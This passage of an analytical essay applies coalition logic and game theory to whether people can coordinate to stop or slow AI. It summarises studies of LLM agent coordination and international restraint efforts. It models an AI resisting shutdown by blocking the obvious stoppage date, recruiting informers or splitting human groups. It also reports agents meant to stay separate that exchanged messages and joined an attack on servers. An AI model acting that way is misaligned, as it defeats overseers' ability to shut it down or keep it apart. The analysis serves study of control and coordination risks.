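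| Nobody can talk, one date | able | able | close to certain |
| Nobody can talk, two dates | able | unable | about 75 per cent |
| Two groups of five that cannot talk to each other, two dates | able | unable | 50 per cent |
| Nobody can talk, five dates | able | unable | about 3 per cent |

In the fourth row, each group agrees on one date at random, so the groups match half the time. That is a lower chance than ten isolated people have with the same two dates. On the third view, organising into separate groups can therefore make people less able to act together.

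## What changes when the other side is a coordinated AI or several AI systems?

In most versions of the stoppage example so far, the AI has only kept running. An AI that can act has an advantage over the people, even if it has fewer actions than they do, because it does not have to coordinate with anyone. These logics count a perfectly coordinated AI as one agent, however many computers it runs on. Hawke's axioms make ordinary and tacit ability equivalent for a single agent, so such an AI can force any outcome in its power without first agreeing on a plan.

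Dispersed people may be unable to bring about an outcome that they could force if they were coordinated. In Hawke's notation for divided coalitions, a thousand perfectly coordinated copies of an AI form one subgroup, while ten isolated people form ten. Ordinary coalition logic ignores this difference and so overstates what the people can do. ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩φ means that the AI can actually bring about φ, but ⟨⟨People⟩⟩φ means only that the people could bring about φ if somebody chose for all of them.

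### Why regularity is a false comfort

Write H for the coalition of all the people. By regularity, which follows from superadditivity, the AI cannot force its own continued running if the people can force a shutdown:

> ⟨⟨H⟩⟩shutdown → ¬⟨⟨AI⟩⟩¬shutdown

If ((H))shutdown is false, the AI may keep running even though it cannot force that outcome, so its inability to force it does not guarantee safety. To show that the AI cannot force itself to keep running, we need only find, for each thing it might do, one combination of human choices that would stop it, even if people could hit on that combination only by luck.

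| What the people can do | Can the AI force itself to keep running? | Might it keep running although everyone wants it to stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Force a shutdown without communicating | no | no |
| Force a shutdown only if they communicate, which they cannot | no | yes |
| Not force a shutdown at all | in some games | yes |

The middle column is the same in the first two rows, so proving that an AI has no means of preventing its shutdown does not show which of these rows we are in. For example, if ten isolated people each pick one of five dates at random, and at least six must pick the same date to shut the AI down, they will usually fail to stop even a passive AI.

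The outcome depends heavily on what happens when people fail to coordinate. Suppose we reverse the rule, so that the AI stops unless at least k people pick the same date to renew its licence. Now anybody who wants the AI to stop can pick no date, while its supporters have to agree on one. Coalition logic gives the people the same powers under both rules, since they can force either result under each. But under the reversed rule, a population that wants a shutdown is certain to get it if nobody picks a date.

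### When the AI can block a date

Now suppose the AI can block any one of the m dates, where m is at least two, as it did earlier by arranging replacement workers. It again chooses at the same time as the people. What each side can force depends on how many people there are.

1. If n is at least 2k, the people can force the stop. At least k of them pick the first date and at least k others pick the second. The AI can block only one of these, so the other stoppage succeeds.
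2. If n is below 2k, the people cannot force the stop. Two dates with k people each would take 2k people, so at most one date can reach the threshold, and the AI might block that one.
3. If n is at least k but below 2k, the AI cannot force itself to keep running either. Whichever date it blocks, all n people might pick another.
4. People who cannot coordinate can never guarantee the stop, however many they are. The rules treat all the dates alike, so reasoning about the rules cannot rule any of them out. Everyone might pick the same date, and the AI might block it.

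Ten people with a threshold of six fall under the third point, and they would need two more people to fall under the first. More generally, if the threshold is k and the AI can block b dates, coordinated people can force the stop exactly when there are at least b + 1 dates and at least (b + 1)k people.

The fourth point differs from the case of a passive AI, where 26 isolated people choosing among five dates were certain to put six on some date. If the AI can block dates, even a million people are not certain to succeed. That is only the worst case, however. If 20 isolated people choose at random between two dates and one is blocked, at least six will still pick the other about 98 per cent of the time. Success becomes very unlikely when the threshold is a large share of a large group. If a stoppage needs 600,000 people out of a million, and each tosses a coin between two dates, the chance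 of success is practically zero.

Ten people can do better than tossing coins separately if they secretly agree on one randomly chosen date. They then have a 1 − 1/m chance of escaping the block. No plan can improve on this against an AI that also chooses at random, because only one date can reach the threshold.

| Number of dates | All ten follow one secret random choice | Each of the ten picks at random |
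|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 per cent | 38 per cent |
| 5 | 80 per cent | 2.5 per cent |
| 30 | 97 per cent | about 1 in 134,000 |

Extra dates help people who can coordinate, since the AI has more to guard, and ruin the chances of people who can't.

Focal points gave isolated people their best chance against a passive AI, but here they become a weakness. If one of two dates stands out as strongly as heads did in Schelling's survey, at least six of ten people will almost certainly pick it. An AI that recognises the obvious date will block it. The stoppage then succeeds only if at least six people pick the other date, which happens about 0.1 per cent of the time.

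*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that gave more than 20 language models the questions earlier experimenters had used to study focal points among people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models often matched each other's answers at least as well as people did. They did worse on questions where the obvious answer depended on local culture, and people clearly beat them on the Nottingham set. Asking the models to pick whatever was most culturally relevant to people closed the gap. The experiment didn't test whether models could predict an answer in order to defeat it, but that takes much the same knowledge as matching one.

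### People the AI wins over or cuts off

An AI may also persuade or pay some people to stay at work. If w people side with it and the others know who they are, the others can still force the stop as long as n − w is at least 2k. With twenty people (n) and a threshold of six (k), the group can lose up to eight people and still force the stop. If it loses fifteen, the remaining five cannot reach the threshold on any date, so the AI's supporters can prevent the stop by picking no date.

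Defectors are a bigger problem when the organisers don't know who they are, because the organisers may then assign all w of them to the date that the AI leaves open. A plan that uses two dates therefore needs k + w people on each, or 2k + 2w in total. If k is 6, a group of twenty can absorb eight known defectors but only four unknown ones.

A single supporter who leaks information can do more damage than several who stay at work. Ten people who have secretly agreed on one of thirty dates have a 97 per cent chance of success, and would have the same chance if four of them dropped out. If the AI learns the date before it chooses, the chance falls to zero. Without an informer, the AI has only beta-effectivity, which means it has a winning reply to each choice the people might make but must know their choice to use it. The two-date plan for twelve or more people works even if the AI knows all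 of it.

But the people must still agree on who takes which date. Twelve people who can all talk to each other can put six on each of two dates and be sure of success. Suppose they are split into two groups of six that cannot talk to each other. Each group can send three people to each date, which again puts six on both. But one group might instead send all six to the first date and count on the other to take the second. Sensible people would probably choose the even split, because it is the only plan that treats both the dates and the groups alike, but they might not. Twelve isolated people cannot use this plan, because each person can take only one date. If each tosses a coin to choose, they succeed 61 per cent of the time.

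An AI that disrupts communication can therefore succeed by splitting people into groups too small to carry out the plan alone, without silencing everybody. Making messages unreliable also helps the AI if people refuse to risk acting without enough others, because the coordinated attack theorem then applies. Such people need a channel that the AI does not control and need to know that the others use it.

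### Several AI systems face the same test

Suppose that two AI systems, instead of one, depend on the same ten people. Both aim to keep the pair running, and each can block one of two dates. Neither can force this outcome alone, but together they can by blocking both dates. If they cannot communicate, they may both block the same date. So they have the ordinary ability to keep running but lack the tacit ability. The people were in the same position when the AI was passive.

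This table gives the chance that a stoppage with a threshold of six succeeds:

| | The AI systems block different dates | Each AI system blocks a date at random |
|---|---|---|
| **The people all follow one random choice** | 0 | 25 per cent |
| **Each person picks at random** | 0 | 19 per cent |

The two systems can force continued running, so by regularity the people cannot force a stop. Now the other side would be wrong to treat this as a guarantee, because the people sometimes get a stop in the right-hand column.

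The systems might also have different aims. If one would rather see the other shut down, it can leave its date unblocked, and the people then face only one block. Two AI systems count as a single opponent only if they share a goal and can settle on a way to pursue it. Experiments are needed to find out whether real systems can settle on a way.

### Working together with messages

Most of the evidence concerns AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a code editor. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two such agents could share a programming job. Its 652 tasks come from twelve open-source software libraries. In each task, two agents receive separate copies of the same program, and each must add a different feature. Each agent sees only its own assignment, but the two can message each other at any time. The features are compatible,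 but building them usually means changing the same parts of the code. The experimenters then merge the two sets of changes, and the pair succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features.

Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25 per cent of the tasks, about half the rate of one agent that built both features itself. Across all five models tested, pairs did 30 per cent worse than single agents on average. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30 per cent with four.

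Messages between the agents reduced conflicting edits, but the agents succeeded about as often when the experimenters banned messages. In one case, two agents agreed on which lines each would edit, but failed because they had never discussed which values their code should use. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures to find the causes. In 42 per cent, one agent announced its plans and the other carried on as though it had not. In 32 per cent, an agent broke a promise or made one that its partner could not check. The remaining 26 per cent were failures of communication, such as unanswered questions. These agents often failed even though they could talk and their tasks did not set them against each other, whereas Hawke assumed that members who share a goal and can talk can also coordinate.

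Other work from 2025 had similar results. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) cites failure rates of 41 to 87 per cent for teams of language-model agents, and performance losses of 39 to 70 per cent from adding agents to tasks that required sequential planning.

These figures are now a poor guide. *Relic* (2026) compares three arrangements on 47 of the CooperBench tasks, all using the newer model Claude Opus 4.6. A single agent completed 26 tasks and an ordinary pair completed 13, so working in a pair was still a handicap with a better model. A pair using Relic's system for organising agents completed 28. Better organisation made up the whole loss, but the pair completed only two more tasks than the single agent.

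Groups can also grow much larger than four. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) attributes the poor results of earlier teams of agents partly to the growing number of messages each agent has to read. It proposes that agents coordinate through a shared medium instead of fixed workflows, a central coordinator or direct messages. Performance on its tasks kept improving as groups grew to 128 agents, and the groups kept working when some agents failed midway.

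In both cases, people designed the organisation. Agents sometimes organise themselves, but not reliably. Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, gave five copies of the same model the same set of mathematical puzzles. Each copy could make only a few measurements per puzzle, so pooling them would help. The copies had access to a message board, but nobody told them to use it or that other copies existed. Only three of the 13 models gained much from the board. Gemini 4 Argon gained the most, with its average score rising from 0.629 to 0.943 out of 1. In one run, its agents asked each other to hold back their measurements until they had a joint plan. Copies of Claude Fable 5.1 mostly solved the puzzles alone and posted their results at the end, when no other copies were left to read them.

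Small differences in instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) found that copies of one model used each other's results in all 50 runs, but in only 1 of 50 after one routine sentence was removed from the instructions. A test that finds no coordination under one set of instructions is therefore weak evidence that the same systems won't coordinate under another. AI systems may also coordinate when nobody intends them to. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on another company's servers.

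### Working together without messages

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models, most of them from late 2025, coordinate in several small games when they cannot exchange messages. In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. She can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that he can see the animal. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. The light being on could mean either animal, so if the two have never agreed on a code, they do best when Alice removes the wall.

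Many of the models signalled anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, used "on" to mean cat, while GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took it to mean dog. Each treated its own reading as the natural one. GPT-5.2 did worse when Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was an identical instance, although one might expect that knowledge to help. As Alice, it removed the wall about 5 per cent of the time, down from about 75 per cent, and otherwise switched on the light, whichever animal it saw.

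Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) obtained much better results with newer models in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*. They asked each model to write a program that would play a cooperative game with unknown partners. Each run had two hours to write and test its program and could not see other runs' work. In one version of the cooking game Overcooked V2, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 231 points when they played with themselves and 218 when they played with programs from other runs. With an older method, in which a program learns by playing with itself, scores fell from 194 points to −30 when separately trained programs played together. Programs written by models from different companies also worked well together. In the card game Hanabi, however, the best specialised systems still coordinated better than the models' programs.

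The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Hayler and colleagues had their models act immediately or write a program in a single attempt, whereas Chirra and colleagues let theirs test and revise. Weaker models did worse even with that opportunity, so both the time to prepare and the quality of the model seem to matter. The later results show that separate AI systems can now prepare compatible strategies without communicating, though mainly in two-player games where nobody was trying to defeat them.

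Members of a coalition may also need to make different choices rather than matching ones. Two AI systems that want to block both dates have to choose differently, and so do people who follow the two-date plan. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of task with copies of 13 models. Each copy was told that its counterparts ran the same model, then chose once without communicating. Scores ran from −1 for the worst possible outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for a standard equilibrium. Several small open-weight models (which anyone can download) did well when they had to match but scored below −0.5 when they had to differ. The two larger commercial models did much better. In games with four to six players, which the paper tested only with the small models, most scores fell below zero once each player had three options.

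### When should many copies count as one agent?

Imas and colleagues offer a way to think about the difference between capable AI systems and systems that work well together. Their model is about firms. Competence determines how much each worker produces, while coordination determines how output per worker changes as the firm grows. If c is the firm's average level of coordination, their main example gives a best size of:

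> 1.75/(1 − c) − 1

At a coordination level of 0.75, the best firm has six workers. At 0.97, it has about 57. As c approaches 1, the best size grows without limit, and above 1 a larger firm always produces more per worker than a smaller one. Competence does not appear in the formula. The model yields four regimes:

| Regime | Competence at tasks | Coordination | Best number of copies in the example |
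|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | at least the human average, but not above the best human at everything | below 1 | about seven |
| Supercompetent AI | above every human at every task | at most 1 | about seven |
| Supercooperative AI | not above the best human at everything | above 1 | no limit except demand |
| Artificial superintelligence | above every human at every task | above 1 | no limit except demand |

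In the second regime, AI systems outperform every person at every task but still work best in small groups, so for this question they would count as many agents. In the third, they are less capable but much closer to the single opponent in the blocking game. Imas and colleagues stress that these are scenarios, not forecasts, and that whether AI will cross the threshold is an empirical question. They judge today's systems to be fairly poor at coordinating. Chirra and colleagues mention about 10,000 agents that collaborated on a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, but the number of agents alone does not show that they coordinate well. Imas and colleagues report that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, credits coordination between agents with less than 10 per cent of recent breakthroughs, and long work by single agents with the rest.

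AI systems might coordinate better than people because software can do things people can't. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) argues that groups of AI systems could become "group agents", with aims and beliefs of their own, as some philosophers think corporations already are. Members could be copies of one system, exchange information far faster than people can, and share what each has learned. Human organisations need layers of managers because nobody can talk to everyone, but an AI at the head of an organisation might be able to. The paper leaves open how much a group of similar systems would gain beyond doing more work in parallel, since human groups get much of their strength from the differences between their members.

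Sharing the same weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, can help copies of a model act alike but make it harder for them to act differently. If two copies receive exactly the same input and no randomness enters their calculations, they must choose the same action, even without communicating. They would always block the same date. To block different dates, they need something that distinguishes them, such as serial numbers, and a rule for using it. In practice, copies have usually had different conversations and their choices involve some randomness, so they can't rely on matching either.

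Copying a system together with its memory is more powerful. One system can choose a date, or work out a complete plan with a part for each serial number, and then duplicate itself. Every copy remembers the plan and knows that the others do too. The copies start out like ten people who agreed on a date last week, except that nobody had to be persuaded. This advantage fades as the copies gain different experiences and have to revise the plan.

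Readable source code might replace binding commitments. Sinishaw and colleagues mention program equilibrium, an idea from game theory in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. In the prisoner's dilemma, the program could be "join if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise refuse". If both players submit it, both join and get 3. A player who switches to any other program is refused and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. But a language model's weights are much harder to interpret than one line of instructions, and two systems with the same weights may act differently if they have received different information. For now, inspecting another system's weights is far from enough to know that it will keep a promise. In CooperBench, broken or uncheckable promises were a common cause of failure.

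People could use predictability too. If an AI's code and information determine which date it blocks, people who can run a copy under the same conditions can find out the date in advance. If there are only two dates and they publish the result, everyone else can see which one is left without further discussion. This would not work if the AI chose at random.

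## Does humanity as a whole have the power to decide what happens with AI?

In coalition logic, humanity as a whole can halt the development of AI. People design the models, make the chips and run the power stations, so the work would stop if everyone involved refused. The industry is so concentrated that a far smaller coalition could stop much of it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) cites an estimate that by late 2025 three companies supplied 88 per cent of the language-model services that businesses build into their own software.

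But deciding what happens with AI takes more than the power to halt it. People would also have to choose between halting, slowing and carrying on, find out whether their choice was working, and change course if it wasn't.

### Setting goals and reaching them

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is one or more states of the world that somebody wants. Control in this sense is close to forcing, in which a coalition confines the result to some set of outcomes. However, in coalition logic every coalition can force a tautology, which is true whatever happens, whereas Chin and colleagues exclude anything that would happen anyway. They also require only reliable success, while forcing guarantees the result whatever outsiders do.

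The larger difference is that forcing takes the goal as given. Chin and colleagues list four requirements for control, and only the third has a close counterpart in coalition logic.

| Requirement | What it involves | How coalition logic treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-setting | Choosing goals, and replacing them when they fail or circumstances change | The goal is whatever φ appears in the formula. |
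| A control loop | Sensing the surroundings, deciding what to do next and intervening, repeatedly | A suitable joint action only has to exist. |
| Requisite variety | Enough capacity to deal with disturbances | The joint action must work whatever outsiders do. |
| Goal alignment | Sub-groups whose goals fit the overall goal and each other | It does not represent what members want. |

Even the third match is approximate, because someone with a working control loop can sense a disturbance before responding. They therefore need only a good response to each disturbance, as in beta-effectivity.

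The first requirement changes the conclusion about some earlier cases. In coalition logic, the ten people whose preferences formed a cycle have as much power as a group can have over their three options, but by Chin and colleagues' definition they are barely in control, because they cannot settle on a goal.

Chin and colleagues think humanity differs in kind from an organised group such as a company, because it has no defined seat of authority, no stated objectives and no designed control loop. Its goals emerge from billions of people interacting through markets, culture and the spread of ideas. This creates a difficulty, because they define an entity as whatever can set goals, yet say that no one sets humanity's goals. They answer partly that institutions sometimes set goals on humanity's behalf, as when the United Nations adopted its development goals or governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol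 on climate change. But control also requires getting countries to pursue those goals, and the United States never ratified Kyoto, while Canada withdrew from it.

They also suggest that the slowness of such institutions may be an advantage, because it gives people time to check that a new goal is a good one. That depends on how long the problem can wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. His estimate is a worry rather than a forecast, but even several more years would be a short time in which to make a treaty.

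According to Chin and colleagues, disruption is enough to make people lose control, even if no AI system gains it. The logic also allows for this, because one side's inability to force an outcome does not mean the other side can force one. In matching pennies, for example, neither player can force a win.

### Why people who notice might still not stop it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how such a loss might happen without any AI system seeking power. It argues that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US output, and about 60 per cent of output goes to pay for labour. If AI replaces most human work, most income will no longer go to workers, and institutions will have less reason to provide what people want.

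Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why people might notice this happening and still fail to stop it.

Competition is the most familiar pressure to hand decisions to AI. A firm that keeps close human oversight of its decisions may lose business to one that doesn't, so managers who resist the change are replaced. Regulation can add to the pressure, because minimum wages, safety standards and payroll taxes apply to human workers and have few equivalents for AI. Workers and firms that expect AI to take over a task soon also invest less in learning it, which makes switching to AI more attractive even before AI can do the job.

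People would also lose their means of resisting. Strikes and boycotts work because employers need workers and sellers need customers. In the stoppage example, suppose the AI system needs at least five of its ten workers to run, so six must stop work to shut it down. If better automation reduces that need to one worker, all ten must stop. If it needs none, the threshold is eleven and no joint action succeeds. In coalition logic, the ten workers have the power to stop the AI even if they cannot agree on a date, but they lose that power in every sense once the AI no longer needs any of them.

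Kulveit and colleagues expect the pressures to spread from one part of society to another, including to the governments that might step in. If voters asked for laws to protect human jobs, companies that profit from automation would spend some of those profits on influencing lawmakers and public opinion, and any favourable laws that resulted would increase their profits. A state funded by taxes from AI companies would need its citizens' goodwill less. It could also use AI to influence their beliefs, making it harder for them to organise.

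People might not notice this decline at first, because rising output could make them richer even as their share of economic power shrank. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the control loop would fail at sensing.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios leave out how societies respond. Feedback in them only reinforces the danger, and society moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks this treats technology as the main actor in history, and he cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, and that their opponents organise in turn. Different political systems may also adopt AI at different speeds.

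The criticism is fair as an argument against inevitability. Amodei calls for slower progress for two reasons: the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, and the fact that AI now helps to build its successors. His call is an example of the negative feedback that Jedlička finds missing. But people can oppose AI without coordinating. A society with marches both for and against AI may be harder to steer than one with no marches, and Jedlička expects serious conflict. If countries adopt AI at different speeds, they will probably also want restraint at different times.

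The scenario also has to explain why people could not recover. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing decisions to AI does not permanently disempower people as long as they keep the right to decide, have something to replace the AI with, and have institutions that can revise the arrangement. These three conditions are easier to check than whether humanity is "in control", and a country could lose one while keeping the others.

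### Is restraint a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance problem?

Many AI developers say that the field is moving too fast, and they keep moving. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, explains this with the same model that he applies to working hours, which have stayed far above the 15 a week that Keynes foresaw in 1930. He lists five conditions for what he calls a structural tragedy:

1. There are several independent actors.
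2. Each chooses between two options, one of which harms the others.
3. The harmful option pays better for each actor, whatever the rest do.
4. Everyone would be better off if all held back than if none did.
5. Agreements are hard to enforce.

The third and fourth conditions make the situation a prisoner's dilemma with many players, and they are enough to prove that a single round has only one equilibrium, which is bad for everyone. Dasdan had his proofs checked by computer, but they show only what follows from the conditions. Whether AI developers meet the conditions depends on what those developers want, and Dasdan claims only that AI development has this structure if certain inequalities between payoffs hold. He also ranks advanced AI above climate change and nuclear weapons on an index of how severe such tragedies are, but he calls the index heuristic and bases it on his own scores for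 each condition.

The third condition is the doubtful one. The political scientist Robert Jervis, whom Dasdan discusses, analysed arms races both as prisoner's dilemmas and as stag hunts, also called assurance games. In a stag hunt, a state prefers to hold back if it expects others to do the same.

Whether a developer is in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends on what it would do if it were certain that all its rivals had stopped. It would carry on and take the lead in a prisoner's dilemma, but stop as well in an assurance game. Public statements rarely settle which game it is in. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that Amodei supports a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China, and warns against the United States delaying alone. This position fits both games, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma also prefers joint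 restraint to an open race and refuses to stop alone. Such a player could truthfully make the same statement and then cheat. Governments may also see this differently from companies. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described America's lead as its best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Someone who holds that view might want to keep the lead even if China slowed down.

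If it is an assurance game, the decision to stop depends a good deal on how bad it is to stop alone. With the payoffs used earlier, Ann should join if she thinks Ben is more than 50 per cent likely to join. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing down American companies would also slow down Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to imitate and fewer advances to steal. If this raised Ann's payoff for joining alone from 0 to 0.5, she should join if she thinks Ben is more than a third likely to. The argument assumes that Chinese developers depend heavily on American work, and it would weaken as they caught up.

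Verification would be enough in an assurance game, because Ann will join once she has good evidence that Ben has. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same evidence helps only if cheats face consequences, and its value then depends on how quickly the others find out about the cheating.

Suppose two developers play the earlier prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each holds back until it discovers that the other has not. If discovery takes d rounds, a cheat gets 4 instead of 3 in each of those rounds, and 1 in every round afterwards. Let q be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if:

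> q^d ≥ 1/3

The threat of racing again later can deter cheating only if there is at least a one-in-three chance that the game is still going when the others find out. If they find out after one round, q, the chance that the game continues after each round, has to be at least 33 per cent. If they take twelve rounds, q has to be at least about 91 per cent. AI may be an especially hard case, since some people think a lead of a few months could be decisive. If they are right, a cheat might win before anybody could respond, and the threat would not deter cheating.

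*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how the US and China could check each other's compliance. It uses lessons from past cooperation to consider how broad aims could become concrete, checkable claims, and discusses methods based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. The methods differ in maturity, and all need more research before both countries could accept them. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites one expert who thinks slowing AI could be harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear treaties. Dasdan reaches a similar conclusion, finding AI the less favourable case on most of the eight dimensions he compares.

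### How states came to protect the ozone layer

States have sometimes given up a profitable technology together. The best-known case is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foams. CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Each country would pay for its own cuts, while the whole world would share the protection. A country that stayed out of the treaty might even take over the business that members gave up.

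The negotiators first made the treaty conditional, like the pledge in the stoppage example. It would take effect only when at least eleven parties accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption in 1986 had ratified it.

Members also had to stop importing CFCs from non-members from 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them from 1993. They later banned imports from non-members of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. As more countries joined, those that stayed out lost more trade. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, Ann gets 4 by refusing while Ben joins, and 3 by joining too. If refusing also loses her more than 1 in trade with Ben, she would rather join. But if Ben refuses as well, he has no treaty obligation to cut off trade with her, and she still does better by refusing. The trade measures therefore turn the dilemma into an assurance game, whereas a fine that applied in every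 case would make joining her best choice whatever Ben did. The economist Scott Barrett gives a similar explanation in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003).

Poorer countries had a different objection. They had done little to cause the damage and wanted affordable refrigerators. The treaty gave them ten extra years to make their cuts, but China and India still did not join. In 1990 the members agreed that richer countries would pay into a fund to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Donors have since paid in more than $4 billion.

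Every member of the United Nations has ratified the protocol. The UN-backed scientific assessment of 2022 found that countries had phased out nearly 99 per cent of the banned substances. It projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over the Antarctic.

Compliance was not perfect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell sharply. Other countries could detect the cheating without anyone's permission because it left a trace in the air. A secret AI training run leaves no such trace, although a large data centre is hard to hide and uses a lot of electricity.

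Chin and colleagues cite the ozone layer as a case where humanity had a working control loop, in which people sensed the damage, decided to ban CFCs and carried out the ban. But it is also an exception to their claim that nobody designed such a loop. The Montreal Protocol requires regular scientific reviews, and its members can vote to tighten the cuts on substances it already covers, which binds even those who vote against. Humanity had no general seat of authority in 1987, but it was able to build one for a single problem.

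How much hope this offers for AI depends on whether cutting CFCs was ever a true prisoner's dilemma, and for the United States it probably was not. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and would bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits even if it acted alone. Only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and some of them expected to sell the replacements. Nobody has a replacement for frontier AI (the most capable models at any time) that offers the same profits and military uses without the risks. AI does resemble CFCs in one way. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so a treaty could deny those chips to countries that did not join.

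### Rules for autonomous weapons

Since 2014, governments at UN arms talks in Geneva have discussed weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. They disagree about whether any rules should be legally binding, and the United States and Russia are among those that have resisted this.

The talks have involved plenty of communication but produced no binding commitment. They work by consensus, so any participant can block the result, as in a stoppage that needs all ten people. The Montreal negotiators avoided this by letting a large enough group go ahead and then putting those who stayed out at a disadvantage.

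Whether a state would gain by breaking a rule matters more than whether the rule is legally binding. A treaty that leaves a state better off if it cheats is not a binding commitment in the sense used here, while even a voluntary rule can hold if no state gains by breaking it when the others keep it. Evidence from the battlefield suggests that these weapons are closer to the case in which a state gains by cheating. Dasdan notes that Russia and Ukraine both rapidly increased their production and use of drones while international talks about weapons continued. Checking compliance would also be difficult, because a software update may be enough to turn a drone that waits for a human decision into one that does not.

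### What the current proposals supply

Efforts in 2026 to slow frontier AI have mostly let people learn each other's views. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. It says that companies and countries are under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories did not agree to stop anything. One of them, John Schulman, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. Like the father's announcement to the muddy children, the statement is useful because many employees may have had the same worry without knowing how many colleagues shared it.

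In September the heads of the four biggest AI labs went further, endorsing a slower pace within nine hours of each other (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). They agreed on an aim, but putting it into practice is harder (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). "Slower" leaves open how much slower, from when and for which models. Companies that all want to slow down can still choose different answers, just as ten people who all want a stoppage can pick different dates.

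Amodei's plan tries to fill some of these gaps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic has committed to this step on its own. Its commitment provides verification, but a company can usually withdraw a promise it makes alone, which is presumably why Amodei also wants governments to require the same of Anthropic's competitors. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, coordination would extend to authoritarian governments as far as possible. These agreements are still proposals, and Amodei acknowledges that some of the coordination between companies would face legal obstacles and need government support.

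An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, shows how the same idea can range from a hope to a law. It has four versions, all of which use tests for dangerous capabilities:

- Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Participating developers agree beforehand to pause under certain conditions.
- One auditor tests the models of several developers, who have agreed that they will all pause if any model fails.
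- The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

The third version removes the need to choose a date, because a failed test is the signal for everyone to stop at the same time, but a developer could still ignore the result. Only the fourth version could bind developers, and only those within reach of the law. The other versions may also break competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Lifland and colleagues likewise propose domestic rules, which they hope to extend to other countries later. If a government enacted and enforced such rules, its companies could stop worrying about one another, but not about foreign competitors.

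The main achievement between the United States and China is a way to talk about AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that in September the two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit but noted that some experts thought the steps were important. Such a channel could keep an accident from looking like an attack, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

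After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent announced a substantive agreement that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how this will work. The agreement may not need much enforcement if neither government wants to let a machine start a war, since each would then keep to it out of self-interest. But the words "major" and "involved" are vague, and a state that feared a faster opponent might start to exploit that.

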